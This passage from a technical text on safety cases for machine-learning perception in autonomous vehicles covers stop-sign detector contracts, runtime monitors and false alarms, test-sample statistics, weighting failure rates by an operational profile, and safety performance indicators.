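Engineers can express the same link as an assume-guarantee contract, which requires the component to deliver a guarantee *G* whenever a set of assumptions *A* holds. For the stop-sign detector, *A* includes the five entries in the table and *G* consists of SR1, SR2 and SR3. The developers provide evidence that the detector satisfies the contract, and the deployment team provides evidence that *A* holds on the road.

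Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from design to operation as

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

Here *m* is the model of the system that engineers analyse, and *x* is the material they use, such as test data. *Ĝ* is the guarantee they establish for *m* and *x*. The symbol *w* is the real system, *e* is its environment, and *u* stands for *m*, *x*, *w* and *e* together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, if the guarantee holds for the analysed system, and the assumptions connecting that system to the real one are true, the guarantee holds in operation.

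If a check shows that *A* is false, the team can't use the formula to conclude anything about *G*. The detector may still work well with an unapproved camera, but the team no longer has a reason to believe that it does. The vehicle should therefore respond to a failed check even if the detector appears to be working.

Contracts can also expose mismatches between components, because one component's guarantee is often another's assumption. Suppose the decision software assumes that the detector misses a sign in at most two of any five consecutive frames. A majority vote over five frames is then always right. Li and colleagues describe a control method whose safety guarantee depends on a similar limit on missing measurements in every time window. SR1 doesn't set such a limit, because it allows misses to be concentrated on a few signs. Engineers who wrote down both contracts would notice this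 mismatch before the vehicle was driven.

For a learned component, the guarantee itself usually rests on tests. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which specify the set of outputs a perception module may produce for each true state of the system. For SR3, that set would contain every position within 1.2 metres of the real sign. Because the module depends on its environment in such complicated ways, engineers check the contract against recorded inputs and outputs. The contract should therefore state how confident those tests allow them to be. (Field data can later change both the contract and that confidence, which is a matter for the discussion of operation and retraining.)

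### Checking the detector without the right answer

All five entries in the table concern conditions around the detector, so they can all hold while the detector misses a sign with faded paint. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often unavailable at runtime. Engineers therefore look for changes in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs instead.

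Output counts are the easiest to monitor. Picardi and colleagues describe a classifier whose safety case assumes that the system will encounter a certain class of object once every 10 hours. A monitor counts how often the classifier reports that class and raises an alarm if the rate changes. A falling count of stop signs could mean that the vehicle has moved to routes with fewer signs or that the detector has begun to miss them.

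Another substitute is agreement between sensors. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, a farming drone has a camera with six colour channels, each analysed separately. When channels 1, 3 and 4 give the same result in the development data, channel 2 might agree with them with a probability of 0.98. A lower rate of agreement in use would suggest that something has changed.

Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they fail for the same reason. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign at 30 mph. They required an average confidence of at least 0.75 by the time the vehicle was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road. In one run in clear weather, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average confidence was effectively zero at 25.55 metres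 and didn't stay above 0.75 until the vehicle was within 13.55 metres.

The five detectors' average confidence was near zero at the point where the vehicle had to brake, which is possible only if all five confidences were near zero. The detectors therefore agreed at that point, and disagreed only when the vehicle was too close to stop comfortably. In another run, with an altered sign in good weather, the average fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres while the spread between the detectors narrowed. All five were trained on the same public dataset and received the same camera images. A laser scanner would fail for different reasons, although an ambulance in front of the sign would block it too.

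This example also illustrates the requirement in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) that a monitor predict a safety violation early enough for the system or its user to prevent it.

Checking physical consistency between frames can reveal errors that no single frame would. Picardi and colleagues would treat a pedestrian's sudden jump to an impossible place as evidence of a failure. A stop sign shouldn't move, which allows a check on SR3. The earlier detector drew boxes 10% too wide, which put a sign at 80 metres about 73 metres away. If the same error persists at 40 metres, the estimate there is about 36 metres. The sign appears to have come 36 metres closer, but wheel measurements show that the car has travelled 40 metres. This check works only for signs the detector has found, because a sign missed in every frame produces no inconsistency.

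A map can help catch the detector's errors. If the map shows a stop sign and the detector reports none, the vehicle can slow down without first determining which is wrong. The map can also expose false reports. In the UK, a vehicle is unlikely to meet a 30 mph sign on a motorway, so Picardi and colleagues propose treating such a detection as a false positive when satellite positioning confirms that the vehicle is on one. But Vassilev and colleagues note that maps can be out of date and that the vehicle may misjudge its own position. They also note that temporary stop signs appear near roadworks and school buses, and a vehicle that dismissed every unmapped sign would ignore these.

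Leading indicators are events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops and handovers to a human driver. Picardi and colleagues recommend monitoring how often these events occur and investigating the cause when they become frequent. The indicators are useful across a fleet but can't protect the vehicle at a particular junction. They also undercount missed stop signs, because a vehicle that misses a sign and drives through an empty junction doesn't make an emergency stop.

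### Learned monitors and their false alarms

A learned monitor is a second model, trained to predict when the first is unreliable. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024), the York researchers and colleagues at Oxford describe a seven-step method for building one. The steps are to identify what degrades the images, create degraded copies, measure the first model's performance on them, label each set of copies by that performance, prepare the training data, train the monitor and test it.

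The monitor was tested with a classifier for speed-limit signs from the earlier DeepCert study. Combining five levels of haze with five of blur gave 25 versions of a set of 4,110 images. The classifier was at least 70% accurate on 15 versions, which were labelled safe for normal operation. It was between 40% and 70% accurate on seven, for which the vehicle would limit its speed. It was less than 40% accurate on the other three, for which the vehicle would stop or hand over to a human. The monitor assigned images to the correct category of the three 92% of the time.

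That result is promising, but every image in a version has the same label, so the monitor learns to recognise haze and blur, not individual mistakes. The 92% is therefore not the share of errors it detects. Even a perfect monitor would report normal operation while the classifier misread up to 30% of signs. A monitor that always reported "normal" would score 60%. The random split also put differently degraded copies of the same photographs in the training and test data, so the monitor may perform worse on new photographs.

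Salvi and colleagues also use their monitor's readable rules during design to choose suitable operating conditions. An assessor can then check whether the limits on those conditions are the same in the development and deployment arguments.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a neural network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range. The out-of-distribution monitor flags images that differ from the training data, using four image properties that include brightness and the amount of edges. The third, which the paper calls a model-scope monitor, checks for internal values in the network unlike those that accompany correct detections.

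Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a learned monitor for a laser-based detector on road scenes. It uses statistics of the detector's internal values over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports tests of another runtime monitor, FAME. The results, with the figures for the runway detector converted to the same two measures, are:

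| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms when the output was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Runway: ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Runway: out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Runway: model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| Runway: all three | 48% | 39% |
| TRIM, least sensitive setting reported | 50% | 24% |
| TRIM, more sensitive | 90% | 64% |
| TRIM, most sensitive of the three | 95% | 76% |
| FAME | 29 of 31 failures | 0 of 100 normal scenarios |

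On the ordinary runway images, the out-of-distribution monitor flagged about a fifth of the detector's errors and about a fifth of its correct outputs, so it did hardly better than rejecting images at random. The detector can handle some unusual inputs correctly and can fail on ordinary ones. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and the detector's error rate fell from 20% on all images to 18% on those that remained. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for deployment in safety-critical systems.

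The out-of-distribution monitor was much better at recognising degraded images. In the densest of three levels of artificial fog, it caught 96% of errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. It recognised the fog well but could barely distinguish the detector's errors from its correct results. It could therefore support the fog entry in the log, but the 96% is not evidence that the vehicle would detect when it has missed a sign. The monitor was also unreliable for some other kinds of damage, catching only 16% of errors under a medium level of frosted blur.

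The detector missed at least one road user in about 153 of every 1,000 test frames. When set to catch 90% of these frames, the TRIM monitor raises about 137 correct alarms and 544 false ones. A vehicle that slowed down at every alarm would do so in two-thirds of all frames. Using several frames instead of one raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704.

The detector's own confidence did worse than chance at flagging frames with errors, with an AUC of 0.436, where guessing gives 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector is sure about. They present TRIM as a low-overhead supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

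FAME's figures are far better, but the test was small. With no false alarms in 100 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a vehicle that met 30 such scenarios a day would react needlessly about once a day. With 29 detections out of 31, the true detection rate could be as low as 79% at the same confidence level.

Vardal and colleagues warn that operators may ignore a monitor that raises false alarms, or turn it off. They suggest that the monitor warn only after several high-risk frames. This would filter out brief false alarms but not ones that persist throughout an approach.

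Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported difficulty finding suitable conditions to monitor. They also didn't want safety to depend on the monitor alone. Part of the problem is that the monitor and the model often share a small computer, so engineers have to prove that a fault in the model can't disable the monitor.

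Given these results, a sensible design would match each response to the reliability of the check. The vehicle can refuse to start automated driving when the camera's model number is wrong, because that check is simple and rarely mistaken. An alarm from a learned monitor might only cause it to save the frames for review or to ease off slightly. (How much credit such a monitor deserves in a failure probability is a separate calculation.)

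### Assumptions nobody wrote down

*Taming Silent Failures* attributes FAME's two missed failures to a gap in the specification rather than a fault in the monitor. No monitor can check a condition that its designers never specified, and such gaps appear to be common. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing and perception, and many analyses appeared to rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. Although these are research papers rather than safety cases, engineers who borrow a method from one also take on its unstated assumptions.

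An assumption can also be too vague to check. Li and colleagues left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could prove them false. "Comparable performance" in DR1 is also untestable until someone specifies how much the two cameras may differ in sharpness, noise and colour.

Hazard analysis is the main way to find missing assumptions before release. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each flow in the system. Applying "late" to the camera images reveals the assumption that the processor keeps up with the camera. Applying "other than" to the signs might remind someone of the hand-held stop boards used at roadworks. The team would then realise that two of its checks, the map and the consistency between frames, rely on stop signs staying where they are.

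Coverage measures can find combinations of listed conditions that the team hasn't tested. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) applied several data-quality measures to a stop-sign recogniser, including one that finds missing combinations. The six features in MLR2 have 1,728 full combinations but only 183 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with low light, so covering every pair is realistic. When Sahu and Carlan added images based on their measures, the recogniser's measured performance fell, which suggests that the original test set was too easy. But these measures can't identify a feature missing from the list, such as snow.

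Field review can reveal conditions that nobody anticipated. After each near miss, driver takeover or disagreement with the map, reviewers can look for the log entry that should have caught the problem. If there is none, they add one and return to the hazard analysis, as the prostate cancer team did.

Reviewing only these events misses failures that trigger no alarm. Sahu and Carlan treat the failures that get past the runtime monitor as a measure of the remaining risk and add them to the next test set. To find such failures, people have to label a random sample of recorded approaches, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong.

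The size of the sample limits which unlisted conditions it can reveal. By the same calculation as for missed signs, a team needs about 3,000 randomly chosen signs for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a condition that affects 1 in 1,000 signs, and about 300,000 for one that affects 1 in 100,000. A large fleet might film 300,000 signs, but few teams could afford to label them, so identifying the rarest conditions depends on somebody thinking of them in advance.

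## Combining test results and runtime checks in one failure probability

The development argument provides a failure rate from tests, and the deployment argument provides monitors that catch some of the remaining failures. To compare a detector with a numerical safety target, an assessor needs one failure probability that accounts for both. How much testing can contribute to that probability depends on how strict the target is.

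### How many tests a target requires

Suppose every trial is independent and fails with the same probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, a team that has seen no failures needs enough trials to make this chance no larger than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

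The earlier figures of 59 images and 2,995 signs come from this formula. Stricter claims need more trials:

| Failure probability to rule out | Confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.002 | 95% | 1,497 |
| 0.002 | 99.99% | 4,601 |
| 0.000001 | 95% | About 3 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% only triples the number of trials needed, whereas lowering the claimed failure probability from 0.002 to one in a million multiplies that number by about 2,000.

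A failure-free test also rejects most good detectors. A detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000 fails half as often as a target of 0.002 allows, but it has only a 1% chance of completing 4,601 trials without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses. In 100,000 images, this detector would miss about 100 signs, and the team could accept up to 148 and still claim a failure probability below 0.002 with 99.99% confidence.

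Frames from the same approach aren't independent trials, so 100,000 frames at about 170 per approach may amount to fewer than 600 trials. Even no failures in those trials would rule out only a failure probability above about 1.5%.

For a whole vehicle, the required amount of testing soon becomes impractical. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the benchmark taken from human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years.

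The calculation also assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). A manufacturer that retrains its detector halfway through can't simply add the miles driven before retraining to those driven after.

The target for one component can be much less strict than the target for the whole vehicle, because the rest of the vehicle prevents many of the component's errors from causing accidents. Testing can therefore support a claimed failure probability of 0.002 for a stop-sign detector, provided that the test images are like those the detector receives on the road.

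### Why the mix of conditions matters

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of stop signs in clear weather and 2% in fog. If 95% of the test images show clear weather and 5% show fog, its overall failure rate in the test is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

On the road, 80% of the signs might appear in clear weather and 20% in fog:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

The detector appears to meet a target of 0.2% but fails more than twice as often as the target allows. Testing it on even a million more images in the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem, because that would only make the 0.195% estimate more precise.

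This detector meets the target only if fog affects less than about 5.3% of the signs it encounters. That share is a deployment assumption, so it belongs in the log with a check and a response. The fog entry in the earlier table limits only how thick the fog may be, so a vehicle could stay within that limit and still encounter fog far more often than the team expected.

The test set doesn't need the same mix of conditions as the road, because the team can weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs on the road. In this example, the team would get the most precise overall estimate from a given number of images if slightly more than half were foggy, because most of the failures and most of the uncertainty come from fog.

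The performance of real detectors also varies between conditions. *CUBICS* describes a test in which a YOLO detector found 65.3% of 24,650 people in a public set of driving images. It found 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If those 22 cases were independent, the true rate in such fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The overall figure looks precise because the clear-weather results dominate it.

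The researchers combined the results for each situation with estimates of how often it occurs. The weighted average was 65.3%, the same as the pooled figure, because the weights were based on the same images as the results. But its stated uncertainty was about 21 times as large, because the calculation included the uncertainty about rare situations. On a road with a different mix of situations, the average would also change.

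Dividing the data more finely leaves some situations with very few examples. The images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method still estimates a 33% chance of success there, because it starts by assuming one success and one failure in every situation. That figure mostly reflects the starting assumption, so a team should treat it as a sign that more tests are needed. Wrong weather labels can also distort the estimates. When the researchers deliberately labeled clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog rose, even though the detector was no better in fog.

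### Weighting local failure rates by an operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting to far smaller divisions. They use an *operational profile*, a probability distribution that describes which inputs the model will receive in use. If Op(*x*) is the profile and *I*(*x*) equals 1 when the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, the probability λ that the model misclassifies the next input is

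λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

They split the inputs into *m* small cells, which turns the integral into a sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the model's failure rate within that cell. With just two cells, one for clear weather and one for fog, this is the calculation that gave 0.48%. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
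2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, using data that represent real use.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Add up the weighted failure rates and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

In a simple demonstration, Dong and colleagues classified points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when they weighted the cells by the profile. The weighted rate is higher because the model made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

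The ordinary error rate on test data was 1.8%. If those data represent real use, as the method assumes, this rate and the 0.49% estimate the same probability. One likely cause of the gap is that the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failure. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the majority answer is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions.

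The paper lists a variance of 0.000004 for the 0.49% estimate and an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. The paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88% for that variance, so either the stated bound is wrong or the figure listed as a variance is a standard deviation.

Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight in their underwater-robot study), estimate the profile from those and test a random sample of small regions. They tried this with a wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Training the model to resist small changes to its images lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such training can make a model less reliable overall.

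Their method covers only classification, and they leave location, timing and tracking to future work. The method could support a claim about missed stop signs but not SR3, which limits the position error. It also depends on several assumptions that are hard to verify, such as independence between the estimates for different cells. For most teams, weighting the results by a few conditions such as fog and darkness is more practical and easier for an assessor to check.

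### Adding runtime checks to the calculation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, extend the calculation to include what happens at runtime. Their example is a separate stop-sign recogniser for public roads in Germany, which decides whether an image contains a stop sign. A dangerous failure occurs when the recogniser misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a dangerous-failure probability of at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

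The calculation has four inputs:

- *p* is the probability that the recogniser misses a sign in the conditions it was built for.
- *q* is the probability that the vehicle is using it outside those conditions, for example after crossing into France.
- *d* is the share of in-scope misses that a runtime monitor detects.
- *e* is the share of out-of-scope use that another runtime check detects.

Without runtime checks, a failure can happen in two ways. With probability 1 − *q* the recogniser is within its scope, where it misses a sign with probability *p*. With probability *q* it is outside its scope, where nobody has tested it representatively. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that it always fails there:

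P(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*

The monitor leaves a share 1 − *d* of the in-scope misses undetected, and the other check leaves a share 1 − *e* of the out-of-scope use undetected. Multiplying each term by the share that remains gives

P(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *e*)

For a target *T*, the highest failure probability that the tests may leave open is therefore

*p* ≤ (*T* − *q*(1 − *e*)) ÷ ((1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))

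In the example, experts estimate *q* at 0.0005, based on where the vehicles have driven and how often signs change. The monitor detected 85 of about 200 misses in a test, which supports a *d* of at least 0.30 at the required confidence. Half of the out-of-scope use takes place outside Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that, so *e* is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Each row of the table adds one factor to the row above:

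| What the calculation includes | New input | Highest permitted *p* | The same, with 0.1% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | None | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Possible use outside the scope | *q* = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of misses | *d* = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of out-of-scope use | *e* = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The tests and the label check belong to the development argument, while *q*, *d* and *e* concern deployment. The formula shows how much stronger one argument must be when the other is weaker. For example, if the team can't justify its claims about the monitor, the developers need a model that meets a stricter limit. The team has to measure *p* on the quantised model.

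### What label errors cost

A test can count a missed object only if the object was labelled. If a labeller overlooks a stop sign behind a branch and the recogniser misses it too, the test records no failure.

Kläs and colleagues split the true misses into those that the test counts and those that it doesn't. The second kind requires a wrong label, so its probability can't exceed the label error rate *l*:

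*p* ≤ *p*(test) + *l*

This assumes that every label error hides a miss, which is pessimistic but sensible, because images that are difficult for people to label also tend to be difficult for a model. A label error rate of 0.001 takes up half of the target of 0.002. In a test of 100,000 images, the number of misses then has to stay below 64 instead of 149. If the vehicle may also leave its scope and has no runtime checks, the team can accept no more than 25 misses.

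In this example, the monitor raises the permitted *p* by about 0.0006. Halving the label errors would raise it by 0.0005, almost as much, and checking labels may be easier than building a monitor and defending its detection rate. To show with 99.99% confidence that the label error rate is below 0.001, the team would have to recheck about 9,200 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes.

The recheck has to measure errors among real stop signs. Suppose 1 image in 50 shows a stop sign, and labellers overlook a stop sign in 1 image in 1,000. They then miss 1 stop sign in 20, although the rate per image looks like the error rate in the example. A correction of 5% would make a target of 0.2% impossible to meet. Rechecking only the images labelled "stop sign" wouldn't find these errors, because the overlooked signs are in the other images.

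### How reliable the combined number is

The formula above differs from the one in the paper because Kläs and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − *q* when they subtract the detected misses. They therefore also subtract misses that happen outside the scope. The difference is negligible in their example, about 0.0000003, and would matter only if vehicles often left the scope.

The stated confidence is also slightly too high. The bounds on *p* and *d* each hold with 99.99% confidence, so each has up to a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 99.98%. A team can easily correct this by calculating each bound at 99.995% confidence.

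A larger difficulty is that *d* is estimated from the model's failures, and a good model produces few of them. The estimate of 0.30 needed about 200 misses in 100,000 images. With that many misses, the team could only claim a *p* of about 0.0026, which exceeds even the highest limit in the table, so the model that provided the evidence for the monitor would fail the test. A much better model might miss only 20 signs, and if the monitor caught 9 of them, the team could claim a *d* of only about 0.11.

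The team can't solve this by measuring the monitor on an old model and then installing it with a new one. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained software to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the runs with a laser-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

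In the lightest traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth version crashed 0.29 times. The monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and its remaining crashes were harder to prevent. With the monitor active, the crash rate was therefore slightly higher for the fifth version than for the second, at 0.125 per kilometre compared with 0.120. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

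Someone who reused the monitor's old success rate would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. The simulated car was far too unsafe for any real road, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. The result is still enough to rule out carrying *d* over from one model to the next without evidence.

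The same could happen to the German recogniser. Suppose retraining lowers *p* from 0.0021 to 0.0015 by removing the misses that the monitor used to catch, so that *d* drops from 0.30 to zero. The probability of an undetected miss within the scope would then rise slightly, from 0.00147 to 0.00150, so the vehicle would be no safer even though the developers would report a better model.

A monitor can also have a high *d* without being useful, because the formula has no term for false alarms. A device that raised an alarm on 30% of images at random would detect 30% of the misses and relax the test limit as much as the monitor in the example. The runway monitor described earlier flagged about a fifth of errors and about a fifth of correct outputs, so its *d* would be about 0.20. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends three separate measures for a monitor: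 the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost because of it. A safety case that gives a value for *d* should state the false-alarm rate next to it.

The formula also counts every detected miss as safe, although the vehicle still has to respond in time. If the response works in only 90% of cases, the effective *d* falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The evidence for that 90% has to come from tests of the whole vehicle.

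Both *p* and *d* depend on the mix of conditions. Suppose the detector that misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 2% in fog has a monitor that catches 10% of the misses in clear weather and 50% in fog. In the test mix, with 5% fog, undetected misses come to 0.14% of signs, which meets a target of 0.2%. In the road mix, with 20% fog, they come to 0.27%, which doesn't. The monitor catches a larger share of the misses on the road, but the detector misses many more signs there. The team therefore has to calculate the rate of undetected misses in each condition and weight it by that condition's share of the road mix.

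No test can supply *q*. Kläs and colleagues accept that teams usually can't derive it from statistics alone and ask experts to err on the pessimistic side. The result is sensitive to their judgement, because the formula assumes that every undetected use outside the scope ends in failure. In the example, if *q* were 0.004 instead of 0.0005, undetected out-of-scope use would take up the entire target, and even a recogniser that never missed a sign in Germany would not meet it. The estimate also rises over time as new sign designs appear, so a safety case should state how long it is valid. (How field data can revise it is a matter for the discussion of operation and retraining.)

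The value of *e* is easiest to defend for simple checks. A team can estimate how often satellite positioning correctly places a vehicle outside Germany. It can't do the same for a learned detector of unfamiliar images, because that would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, including signs that nobody has designed yet. The team can measure the detector's false-alarm rate on in-scope images and compare the detector with others on particular datasets, but neither result establishes what share of real out-of-scope use it would catch. Kläs and colleagues recommend installing these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to count them in the calculation. In their example, *e* therefore includes only the positioning check, and the other half of the out-of-scope use, such as redesigned signs within Germany, counts as undetected.

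## Keeping both arguments valid through operation and retraining

The failure probability in a safety case applies to a particular model and monitor, and to the roads engineers expect the vehicle to drive on. Any of these can change after release. The team then has to notice that a claim has become false and repair the safety case, preferably without repeating all the work behind it.

### Safety performance indicators

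UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep checking their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

A blog post on the standard, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), explains why the threshold and the claim matter. A 1% miss rate on one camera isn't an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and where the vehicle drives. Smooth cornering is worth measuring for passenger comfort, but it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

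Four SPIs for the stop-sign vehicle might be:

| Measured quantity | Threshold | Claim that fails | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signs never recognised, in a labelled monthly sample | 0.2% | The detector meets its failure target | Leading |
| Share of stop signs that appear in fog | 5.3% | The test results, weighted for the road, meet the target | Leading |
| Longest processing time for a frame | 0.2 seconds | Platform differences don't compromise the requirements (G6.2) | Leading |
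| Collisions after a missed stop sign | 1 per 100 million km | The vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable | Lagging |

Lagging indicators, unlike leading indicators, count harm that has already happened. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also recommends comparing the risk predicted from the leading indicators with the incidents that followed, and recalibrating those indicators if the two differ.

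An SPI can disprove a claim but can't prove it. For example, the detector could miss every sign with a new design while its overall miss rate stays below 0.2%, because the new signs are still rare.

Some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one collision of a certain kind per 100 million km, a single collision doesn't refute it. A fleet with exactly that collision rate has a 63% chance of at least one such collision in 100 million km, but only a 2% chance of four or more.

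Ratiu and colleagues argue that using SPIs needs an argument of its own. The manufacturer has to show that it has defined enough SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately. The response can range from lowering speed to closing some routes or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

The time available to detect a fault depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault causes one collision per million km and each vehicle drives 200 km a day. A fleet of 100 vehicles would have a collision about every 50 days, and a fleet of 10,000 about every 12 hours. A monthly sample might reveal the fault in time for the small fleet but would be too slow for the large one.

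The chosen SPIs may also be the wrong ones. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to detect this. One counts losses that occurred even though no SPI lower in the safety case had been violated. If a vehicle hits another after missing a stop sign and every leading indicator was normal, the team needs better leading indicators. This check works only after a loss, so it can't replace choosing SPIs carefully at the start.

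*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about how to act on the results.

### Updating confidence in a claim

With an ordinary SPI, a claim either stands or falls. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead give each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

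belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at construction sites. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Dividing each count by 2,442, which is their sum plus 2, gives a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043, leaving an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then use their judgement to add some uncertainty, because the test data may have flaws that the counts don't reveal.

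The figure of 0.956 is the detector's recall, the share of cones it finds, not the probability that a claim about recall is true. With these counts, "recall is at least 90%" is almost certainly true and "recall is at least 97%" is almost certainly false, but the formulas give 0.956 for both. An assessor should therefore ask which statement the belief refers to.

In operation, a monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. It uses the same formulas to turn every ten frames into a new opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 that the SPI holds, with an uncertainty of 0.17.

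The method then updates the claim in two steps. The first adds the new counts to the old ones, as an ordinary Bayesian update would. Belief based on a large body of old evidence changes slowly under such an update. If two of the ten new frames contain violations, belief in the claim falls only from 0.9558 to 0.9551.

Herd and colleagues consider this too slow for a safety warning, so the second step moves part of the belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI. If the share moved equals that disbelief, which is 2 ÷ 12 in this case, belief in the claim falls to about 0.80. Belief then takes roughly 7,500 frames without a violation to return to 0.95, or about four minutes at 30 frames a second.

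The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator. In one scenario the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Confidence in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. By the end, belief and uncertainty were both lower than at the start. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left some uncertainty because it supplied too little evidence.

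These runs show that the numbers move in the intended directions, but not that a belief of 0.80 is the right response to two bad frames. The quick reaction also means that belief no longer estimates a failure rate. Each violation removes the same share of belief, whereas each good frame adds less as evidence accumulates. Under the assumption above, if a detector violated the SPI in a steady 1% of frames, belief in its claim would fall to around 5% after 20,000 frames, even though its performance had never changed. Discounting old evidence would limit the decline, but Herd and colleagues leave the details to future work.

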